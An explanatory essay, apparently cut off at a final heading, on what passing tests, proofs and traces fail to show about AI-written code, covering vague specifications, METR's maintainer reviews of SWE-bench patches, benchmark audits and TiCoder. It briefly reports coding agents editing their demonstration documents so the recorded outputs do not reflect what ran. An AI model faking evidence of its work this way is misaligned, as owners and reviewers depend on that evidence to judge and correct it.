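# The judgment that remains after AI-written work passes its tests, proofs and traces

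## What a passing test, proof or trace shows and what it leaves open

AI coding agents are programs built on large language models that write, run and revise software with little step-by-step direction from a person. They write code faster than people can read it carefully, so the people who rely on them have begun to ask for evidence along with the work. Mathematicians can also ask for evidence when an AI system writes a proof. An evidence artifact is a test result, a proof, a record of a run or a similar object that comes with a piece of work and lets someone else check a claim about it. It can establish that a property holds, but not that anyone wanted that property. The remaining judgment is the set of decisions a person still has to make about the property after the evidence has passed.

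The owner of a piece of work answers for it, so the owner's intent is the one that counts. The implementing agent writes the code or the proof, and often the evidence too. A reviewer decides whether to accept the result. One person can be both owner and reviewer, though in open-source projects a contributor typically owns a proposed change and a maintainer reviews it. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules forbid an AI agent to add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution, and they require the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. One reason for such rules, given in the developer Simon Willison's *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025), is that nobody can hold a computer accountable. Willison also wants each change to come with a demonstration that it works and a test that fails if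 someone undoes the change. A contributor who omits these leaves the real work to the reviewer.

Owners rarely write down everything they want a program to do. The program's intended behavior is everything its owner wants it to do, whether written down or not. A specification is an explicit statement of required behavior that someone can check the work against, and a test suite is a partial specification.

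### One request and three kinds of evidence

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts with a seemingly simple request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this can mean keeping one copy of each number ("keep-one"), which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once ("drop-all"), which gives [1,3,4]. According to Lahiri, a typical language model writes a keep-one program.

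Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, took this ambiguity from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises. The programmer meant drop-all, but the written description left the point open. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, describes the same misreading in a formal specification that GPT-4 wrote for a drop-all task. The specification required keep-one, and the people who labeled the dataset by hand marked it as wrong.

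Suppose, then, that the owner wants drop-all and the agent has written keep-one.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. If the input and expected output are both [1,2,3], the keep-one program passes, but so would a drop-all program or one that returns its input unchanged. These three programs give different outputs for [1,2,3,2,4], but a test with that input needs an expected output, and choosing between [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4] is the decision at issue. An agent that writes its own tests is likely to choose expected outputs that match its own reading of the task.

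A formal proof covers far more inputs than tests do. The agent states a property in a formal language and writes a proof of it. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and rules. In programming languages built for verification, such as Dafny, the property is usually a postcondition, a condition that the output must meet whenever the program finishes. A precondition may restrict the inputs. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) states that verified code is correct on every input that the specification admits, including inputs that no test exercises.

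"Correct" here means correct by the specification. Suppose the agent proves that the result never contains a repeat. This theorem is true of the keep-one program on every list of integers, but it is also true of a drop-all program and of a program that always returns the empty list. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but the property doesn't distinguish the two readings on any of them. The restriction to inputs "that the specification admits" matters too. If the precondition requires that no number occur twice in the input, even a program that returns its input unchanged passes verification, because the precondition excludes every list on which it would go wrong.

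A trace is a record of what a program did in one run. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), an activity report from a European research network, describes runtime verification, the field that checks such records against stated properties, as giving very precise information about the run but limited coverage. A trace of the keep-one program running on [1,2,3,2,4] would contain the output [1,2,3,4], and an owner who read that line would see the mistake at once. A trace of a run on [1,2,3] would not reveal it. Since a trace, unlike a test, contains no expected answer, somebody has to read it or compare it with a specification. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, automate the comparison for programs that run across several machines. They find it very useful for catching discrepancies, but note that a match is no formal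 guarantee of correctness, even when the specification has been extensively verified.

A better property can settle the ambiguity and still accept a wrong result. Lahiri offers a postcondition for the drop-all reading with two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], this rules out [1,2,3,4] because 2 occurs twice in the input. But it still accepts [4,3,1,1], because 4, 3 and 1 each occur once in the input and no other number does. Neither condition restricts the order of the result or how many times a number may appear in it, so a program that drops the repeated numbers but duplicates others would verify.

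GPT-4's postconditions in the study by Endres and colleagues are even looser. The one for keep-one only compares the number of distinct values in the two lists, so [7,8,9,10] satisfies it. The one for drop-all is only Lahiri's opening condition, which the empty list satisfies.

The owner would surely mind the doubled 1 in [4,3,1,1], but it is hard to say without asking whether they would mind the order. If the order does matter, the specification needs further conditions. The shortest way to write them all is to require that the result equal the list of numbers that occur once in the input, in their original order. That requirement is very nearly the program itself, so for a function this small, a specification that leaves nothing open takes about as much reading as the code.

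### Genuineness, the link to the specification, and intent

Passing evidence can mislead in three ways. It may not be genuine, as when the tests never ran or the proof has a gap. It may be genuine but have no bearing on the specification. Or it may bear on a specification that does not state what the owner intended. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same division for AI-written programs with proofs. It measures separately whether the verifier accepts a program, whether the proof obligation refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the requirement. The paper objects to the common practice of reporting only the verifier's acceptance rate.

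In practice, the evidence an agent gives for its work may not be genuine. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built* (Willison, 2026) presents Showboat, a tool that agents use to demonstrate a new feature by building a document of commands and their outputs. Willison has seen agents edit the document directly, so the outputs in it may not reflect what happened. Automatically rerunning the commands or tests where the agent cannot interfere can address much of this problem.

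The tools for checking proofs are more developed. Lean is a language for writing and checking mathematical proofs. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file that states what must be proved, without the proofs, and the AI agent submits a solution. Comparator then confirms that the solution proves exactly those statements, that every definition they depend on is unchanged, that the proof checkers accept the proofs, and that the proofs use only permitted axioms. Passing shows both that the proofs are genuine and that they prove what was specified, provided the trusted base is sound. The trusted base is the software and assumptions that any proof relies on without establishing them.

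Elsewhere the link is harder to check mechanically. Vempaty and colleagues use a scan of the program text that takes under ten milliseconds per component and accepts a Dafny method only if at least one postcondition mentions something defined in the separate specification file. They acknowledge that the scan rejects a meaningful postcondition written inline and accepts one that mentions a definition that is always true.

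No comparable tool can check whether a specification matches what the user intended. The Lean Language Reference lists human error in the trusted statement among the problems that remain after its strictest check. Ma and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee that a specification matches an intent expressed in ordinary language. Lahiri's explanation is that the specification is formal and the intent is not, so the two can't be formally compared, and only the user can say whether the specification is right. Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes the product people need. A proof of the no-repeats property verifies the keep-one program, but it doesn't show that the specification describes what people need.

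### How a specification can be right or wrong

Five terms describe the quality of a specification. The examples below assume an owner who wants drop-all with the order of the list unchanged.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | No correct implementation violates it | "No number appears twice in the result" |
| Complete | Every incorrect implementation violates it | "The result is the input without any number that occurs more than once, in the original order" |
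| Weak | Some incorrect implementation satisfies it | Lahiri's two conditions, which admit [4,3,1,1] |
| Vacuous | It excludes nothing, because it demands nothing or assumes something impossible | A postcondition that reads simply "true" |
| Faithful | It covers everything the request asked for, not only part of it | For "remove duplicates on import and on export", a specification of both functions |

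A postcondition that is only sound or only complete is of little use. The postcondition "true" is sound because it never rejects a correct result, and a condition that no program can meet is complete because it rejects every wrong one. The no-repeats property is sound but weak. "The result is in ascending order" is unsound because it rejects [4,1,3], the correct answer for the input [4,1,3].

Ma and colleagues separate faithfulness from completeness, though the two look similar, because they judge completeness function by function and a real repair often spans several functions. A specification can define exactly what the import function must do but let the export function do anything. Ma and colleagues also ask that a specification be admissible, meaning that its precondition excludes no input the program should handle. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the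 case of a letter and returns other characters unchanged. Its AI-written precondition excludes valid characters such as "+", and its postcondition allows any result for some inputs. The verifier accepted this specification, even though it needs a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition.

A proof can also be vacuous because its assumptions are impossible to meet. *KaPilot* (2026) gives the simplest example, a precondition of "false". No input ever meets it, so every claim about the outputs holds. Kani, the verifier used in that work, can detect this by checking whether execution ever reaches the annotated point. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term "vacuity" to work from 2001 on formulas that pass only because the situation they describe never arises.

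A machine can decide some of this without knowing the intent. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) classifies a specification by the set A(x) of all outputs it allows for an input x. The specification is vacuous if no input meets the precondition. Otherwise, it is strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every input that meets the precondition, weak if A(x) has more than one member for some such input, and infeasible if A(x) is empty for some such input. Lahiri's postcondition is weak in this sense as well, because A([1,2,3,2,4]) contains [1,3,4], [4,3,1], [4,3,1,1] and infinitely many others.

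The two senses can come apart, though. If the owner does not care about order, a specification that leaves order open excludes every wrong program and still counts as weak for Silva and colleagues. And a specification that demands keep-one, in order, allows a single output for every list. It is strong, and for this owner it is wrong. (Usage varies in the literature too. *VERINA* (2025) calls a postcondition unsound when it accepts incorrect outputs, which in the terms above makes it incomplete.)

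### Whether judgment shrinks or moves

In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal proofs of software cheap. He says the challenge will then be to define the specification correctly, but he still thinks this is progress because writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. Both of these claims need to be stated more precisely.

The claim that requiring evidence shrinks oversight means that people exercise less judgment with the same or a lower error rate. If it only moves oversight, they exercise as much judgment as before but now apply it to the specification. In both cases, an error is accepting work the owner did not want or rejecting work the owner wanted. If people judge less and err more, they are providing less oversight, and neither claim is supported.

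How much work an agent's evidence saves depends on what it is compared with. Kleppmann compares it with handwritten proof, where the saving is enormous. The operating system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Few owners of ordinary software would ever have paid for that. For them, the alternative to an agent's evidence is a person reading the code, or nobody reading it. On that comparison, the remove-duplicates example favors "moves", because the keep-one program has one line of working code while Lahiri's postcondition has two, and a reader of the postcondition still has to notice what is missing. The result may well be different for larger programs, if what their owners want is much shorter to state than the code that does it.

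A case bears on the question only if there is a record of what a machine checked, what someone still had to read, and how often that person's judgment was wrong. People seldom collect the last of these. In the study by Silva and colleagues, a machine had verified 218 Dafny methods against their specifications, and people had labeled each specification strong or weak. Certificates that a machine can recheck contradicted 20 of the labels (9.2%), and in 19 of those people had labeled a weak specification strong. Part of the disagreement could come from the definition, which counts any freedom in the output as weakness, even if that freedom is wanted. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from testing the reference specifications in two published benchmarks. Roughly 10% of these specifications, which were meant to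 serve as the right answers, were either too loose or wrong about the intended output.

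## Maintainers' verdicts on AI patches that passed their tests

Open-source projects are a good place to study how people judge code that has passed its tests, because they archive the tests with each accepted change and the people who decide on changes are still available to give a verdict. A contributor submits a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code, as a pull request (PR), and the project merges it if the maintainers approve. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR asked maintainers to review AI-written patches, most of which had already passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard benchmark for AI coding agents.

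Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that one of twelve Python projects has since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the two groups of tests that the grader then runs. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed on the old code and should still pass. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups. New or changed tests come from the same pull request as the reference patch, which is the human-written fix that the project accepted.

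These tests are better evidence than an agent would normally provide, because people wrote them and the agent can't fit them to its own misreading of the task. But they are still a partial specification, limited to what someone thought to test at the time.

### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing framework pytest. Together they covered 95 of the 500 issues. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

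Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issues were open. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. Maintainers saw the same issue several times, with patches from different models, but METR found no sign that this made their reviews harsher or more lenient.

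METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written a patch. This matters because reviewers treat AI-written code differently when they know its origin. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about changes that had already passed automated checks. For changes that only added tests, 79.5% were willing to accept a human's version without further explanation, and 61.5% were willing to accept an AI's. For refactors, which reorganize code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. METR concedes that its blinding was imperfect, because AI code has recognizable patterns and a maintainer might remember a fix that the project had merged.

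The maintainers reviewed the AI patches mixed with 47 reference patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 32 of the reference patches, or about 68%.

### Dividing by the human baseline

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of the issues and maintainers would merge them on 34%. Comparing these figures directly overstates the model's shortfall, because maintainers also reject some human patches. METR therefore divides the maintainers' figure by 68%, their acceptance rate for the human-written reference patches, which raises it from 34% to 50%. It divides the test figure by 100%, because every reference patch passes the tests, leaving it at 60%. The gap shrinks from 26 points to 10.

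In the real data, the average gap across the five models is 24.2 percentage points after this adjustment, with a standard error of 2.7, and 34.9 points without it. METR charts the rates for each model, but the two gaps are enough to work out the average rates.

| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of issues, unadjusted | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Divided by the result for reference patches | 57.6% (÷ 100%) | 33.4% (÷ 68%) | 24.2 points |

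On these averages, maintainers would merge about 39% of the AI patches that pass, or 58% after adjusting for noise. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after that adjustment. LeadDev, a trade publication, puts the share rejected at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

The adjustment is reasonable, but it is based on only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for the 68% therefore runs from about 54% to 80%, and using those two values in the division gives gaps of about 15 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A gap remains at both ends of the interval, but its size is much less certain than a standard error of 2.7 suggests.

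Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a mergeable patch but never accept an unmergeable one. If they accepted one in ten unmergeable patches, the same verdicts would imply that about 51% of the passing AI patches were mergeable, instead of 58%.

METR also tried a more lenient criterion, asking maintainers how far each patch had come toward being mergeable and counting anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the reference patches met or exceeded that mark. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so roughly a third of it seems to come from patches that the maintainers considered nearly mergeable.

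### Wrong behavior and bad code

Maintainers can reject a patch even when the tests missed nothing about the program's behavior. METR's maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejection. "Core functionality" meant the patch did not correctly resolve the issue or had bugs, and "breaks other code" meant it broke something elsewhere in the project. In both cases the program does the wrong thing although its tests pass, so the tests were a weak specification. "Code quality" covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards, and a patch with those faults may behave exactly as intended.

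METR charts the split for each model but gives no overall percentages. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed at the core task. With Claude 4 Opus, many of the issues that had failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

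The 24.2 points are therefore an upper estimate of how often the tests let wrong behavior through, and probably well above the true rate. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that stronger tests for the same benchmark reject about 19% of the patches that pass the original tests, while METR's maintainers rejected about 61% before any adjustment.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a quality fault in *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presents a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. The task asked for a single function through which a program prints all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the other lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes where the function sends its output, the warning will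 be split between two places. The maintainer made this a ground for rejection, and no test of the program's present behavior could have found it.

Behavior and quality are harder to separate when a project has requirements that the issue never mentions. *SWE-Gate* (2026) collects requirements that maintainers raised during review and turns them into separate tests. In one case from the Python library Pydantic, a patch could add the requested feature and still fail on compatibility. Many patches that passed the functional tests broke such requirements. These requirements are as much a part of the intended behavior as those stated in the issue, but a machine can check them only after someone has thought of them and put them into words.

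### How far the maintainers' verdicts can be trusted

METR's maintainers rejected 15 of 47 human-written patches that had originally been merged. If the original merge shows what the project wanted, that is a high error rate for the people whose judgment is supposed to decide whether a patch is good enough. Some of the 15 rejections may not be errors, because a project's standards change over the years, the maintainers had to judge each patch without its original discussion, and the patch may have had real faults. METR suspects that judgments about the last improvements needed before a merge are subjective, since the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable on average.

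The study didn't measure how often two maintainers would agree on the same patch. Scikit-learn had two reviewers, but METR divided the patches between them at random. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their results can't distinguish a strict reviewer from a project with high standards. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest.

*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) measured disagreement directly, using 49,694 reviews from two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt. Reviewers there give patches positive or negative scores, and between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions studied received both. When the opposing scores were equally strong, the projects eventually merged 71% of the patches. Split scores in those projects led to discussion and revision, neither of which METR's setup allowed.

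Agreement is no higher on finer judgments. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and pairs of them agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. *VeeReview* (2026) had people label whether the work in agents' pull requests came with matching verification. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.154, well below the study's required minimum of 0.61. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

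Maintainers also accept work that doesn't do what it claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI-written changes meant to make software perform better. Of 30 that projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement by the paper's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with these changes also passed on the code before the fix, so they could not have shown that the fix did anything. Applying Willison's rule that a test must fail if someone undoes the change would have exposed this.

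All this limits what a reference patch or a merge can prove about intent. It doesn't show that the test scores are right, though, because random disagreement should affect human and AI patches equally, and the AI patches still did considerably worse under the same reviewers.

### The study's limits and the newer models

METR's study differed from ordinary review in some ways. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the automated tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change. Each agent had one attempt at each issue and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch before anyone merges it. METR therefore does not claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable work, and it thinks better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The patches were also small, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. METR's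 *Research Update* (2025), an earlier study in which its own staff did the reviewing, used 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines, but it tested only one model.

METR's evidence on the trend is weak. The maintainers' acceptance rate appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Restricting the sample to models that were the best available at their release cuts the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and when only scikit-learn is counted, the difference changes sign. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post from the blog Entropic Thoughts, argues that acceptance did not improve at all during 2025. A flat line predicted the merge rates better than METR's gentle slope did. Commenters objected that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones. With only five models, the evidence for either line is weak.

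Anthropic released the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, and no one appears to have repeated it with that model's successors. The closest equivalent is FrontierCode, whose 150 tasks come from maintainers of 36 projects. The maintainers wrote down in advance what would make a patch mergeable, and software applies their criteria. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set and 34.3% on the hundred hardest tasks. These are weighted scores on different and harder problems, so they can't be compared with METR's rates, but they suggest that models much more capable than those METR tested still had difficulty writing mergeable code.

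Lu and colleagues report that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. They tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, tried to make a valid but unusual one fail, and wrote four solutions of graded quality to calibrate the scoring. Here oversight has moved almost entirely into the specification rather than shrunk. That much work makes sense for a benchmark because many models will take the same test, but few owners would do it for a patch they need once.

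For ordinary review, what matters is how long judging a patch takes compared with how long writing one would take. METR asked its maintainers for both times but did not report either in its write-up.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from an older benchmark. Three software experts independently examined each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 made it into the new benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review of 138 of those 500, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised.

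They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, or "unsound" in the terms used for specifications, because they required details of one particular implementation. One task is to make the code-checking tool pylint read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the reference patch introduced but the issue never mentions. A patch that does the job with a different function name fails at the import, before the tests compare any results.

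Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, because they checked for behavior that nobody had asked the agent for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug in a function, but the original pull request fixed three, and its tests cover them all. The tests matched what the project wanted at the time, but they were unfair to an agent that had been told about only one of the bugs.

A pass on such a task can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter from the reference patch, `edit_only`, that the issue did not clearly call for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later Django release, so its pass is hardly evidence that it had worked out what the issue required.

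OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published neither audit's labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check them.

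The Pro audit found that some tasks had overly strict tests and some had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Thin tests were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agents' review. Datacurve, a company that compared SWE-Bench Pro with a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, tried to measure both kinds of error on actual patches. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that on 30 random Pro tasks the tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. A language model decided which patches were correct, so these rates depend on its judgment.

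METR found far fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers saw 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a patch for only one of those issues (3.7%). This is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4%, which is the share of tasks with serious faults among those a strong model kept failing. METR instead counted failing patches that a maintainer would still have merged. Its figure should be much lower, because most failing patches may simply be wrong and maintainers can reject a correct one for its style.

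It is also very uncertain. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not randomly selected, and one case in 27 (3.7%) is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 18%. METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. Correcting for the 3.7% rate barely changes the results, but at 18%, the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers would fall from 24.2 points to about 13.

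Reviewers differ considerably on how many of the benchmark's tests are faulty. In June 2025, Brand and Denain examined 40 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, called 14 of them invalid, and estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty tasks, so the error rate would be 16% even if every unaudited task were sound. Reviewers can therefore disagree about whether a test checks for the right thing, just as they can about whether to merge a patch.

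Stricter tests create a new form of this problem. Shen and colleagues took 90 Django patches that had passed the original tests, labeled each by whether it also passed stronger ones, and then checked every label against written rules. The check changed eleven labels. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, seven of them because the stronger test required a detail such as a helper's name or the wording of a message, and three went from correct to wrong. Of the 55 patches then labeled wrong, 32 had failed a test that checks for something the issue may not require.

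## Asking the user to judge a few chosen examples

The tests in SWE-bench came from people who had already fixed each issue, but the owner of new code usually has no such tests. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, has a language model propose tests and asks the user to approve or reject a few of them before reading any code. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tried it with programmers.

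### How TiCoder chooses its questions

The user describes a function in ordinary language. In the 2022 experiments, a model then wrote 100 candidate programs and 50 tests, each pairing an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs the candidates on the test inputs and turns their outputs into further tests, so if any candidate handles an input correctly, the correct output is among the proposed outputs.

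Each test splits the candidates into those that pass and those that fail. TiCoder scores the test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger, leaving out candidates that crash. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the candidates agree scores 0. The user sees the highest-scoring test and answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".

After a "yes", TiCoder discards every candidate whose output differs from the proposed one, and after a "no", every candidate whose output matches it. An answer of "undefined" discards nothing and is for inputs the function was never meant to handle, such as -4 for a square root. The cycle repeats until the tests or the allotted questions run out. The user then receives the approved tests and a ranked list of the surviving programs.

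Lahiri illustrates this with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." One proposed test says that [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3]. Another says that [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. Suppose the candidates include these three programs:

| What the program returns | Output for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | Output for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
|---|---|---|
| Each shared number once | [2,3] | [2] |
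| Every item of the first list that also occurs in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| One item for every matching pair | [2,3] | [2,2,2,2] |

The user says yes to the first test, which discards none of the three programs, and no to the second. TiCoder then drops the candidates that return [2,2]. Lahiri takes the "no" to mean that the result should not contain repeats, and says TiCoder drops the candidates that keep them. But the program in the last row also keeps repeats, and it survives because its output is not [2,2]. A variant of TiCoder lets a user who rejects an output type the right one, and typing [2] here would discard both wrong programs.

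### How many readings a few answers can separate

A yes-or-no answer splits the remaining readings of a request into two groups, so k answers can tell apart at most 2^k readings. Three answers could be enough for 8 readings, five for 32, and seven for 100.

In practice, each answer usually eliminates fewer than half the candidates, mainly because few tests split them evenly. If each test splits them 90 to 10 and the user's answer always favors the larger group, it takes seven answers to eliminate half the candidates, compared with one answer if the split were even.

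Some of the user's answers eliminate no candidate programs. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a function, `zero_count`, for which the highest-ranked test used an empty list as input. Of 80 distinct candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The test scored 8/11, or 0.73, because crashes are left out of the score. But the reference program also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and all 80 candidates remained.

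In simulations, most of the improvement came with the first answer. The benchmark's reference program stood in for the user and answered every question correctly. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct for 67.1% of tasks. With TiCoder, the top-ranked program was correct for 81.6% after one answer and 83.7% after five. The highest possible score was 87.4%, the share of tasks for which at least one of the 100 candidates was correct.

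In the 2022 experiments with OpenAI's Codex model, Lahiri and colleagues found that one well-chosen question helped almost as much as five random ones. They reached 70.7% on MBPP after one well-chosen question and 85.9% after five, compared with 63.2% and 71.9% when the questions were chosen at random.

### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues then tested whether people could give useful answers. Lahiri describes the participants as 15 professional developers, but the study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia.

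Each participant did three tasks adapted from MBPP, with up to 15 minutes for each:

- Recognize a string made of two lowercase sequences joined by one underscore.
- Find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0.
- Find the largest product of an increasing run of adjacent numbers.

Every task came with five AI-suggested programs, four of them buggy, and participants had to say which, if any, was correct. They used a different assistant for each task, in varied order. One assistant showed all five programs at once. Another began with two tests for participants to mark as pass or fail, and with the third, participants gave the expected outputs instead. Correct answers to the tests eliminated one or two of the buggy programs.

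| | No questions | Pass or fail | Type the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Mean time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not. Participants' cognitive load, self-rated on a standard questionnaire, fell significantly with both versions of TiCoder. The differences in time were not significant.

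Eliminating programs can't explain much of the improvement by itself. A random pick would be right 20% of the time among five programs and 25% to 33% of the time among three or four. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that the tests also gave people something concrete to reason about and a starting point for further testing.

By the standard set earlier, this is evidence that oversight can shrink, since people reported less effort and made fewer errors. But the evidence is weak because each percentage comes from only about 15 attempts. Taken separately, the 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 64%, and the 84% with one from about 59% to 95%.

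The study also provides little evidence about ambiguous requests. MBPP's original wording for the underscore task doesn't specify how many sequences are allowed, but the study's version specifies two. The researchers answered questions about the instructions so that participants would know what to look for. They measured how well people recognize a program that meets a clear request, and the right program was always among the five.

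### Why the user has to answer

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. A specification can be the oracle for code, but Lahiri argues that the specification has no oracle except the user. Existing tests and documentation can serve as proxies, but they are evidence of what someone wanted earlier and may not cover the new request.

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, make the same argument using sets. Let U be the set of all programs the user would accept, and S the set of programs that satisfy the specification. A verifier can show that a program is in S, but not that it is in U, because only the user knows what U contains. Even a good specification usually leaves S larger than U. For example, "Create a file at /some/path" omits the file's contents, owner and permissions.

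Astrogator generates code for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. It asks the user to confirm a formal query that resembles ordinary language, then checks programs against that query. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. TiCoder's examples are easier to judge than a query, but each covers a single input. A query covers every situation, though the user has to notice what it omits.

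The user is the only oracle, but can still be wrong. In the missing-number task, one test used the list [1,2,4,6], for which the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have accepted a proposed output of 3. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program, so the researchers consider an option to skip a question essential.

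### Misreadings that all the candidates share

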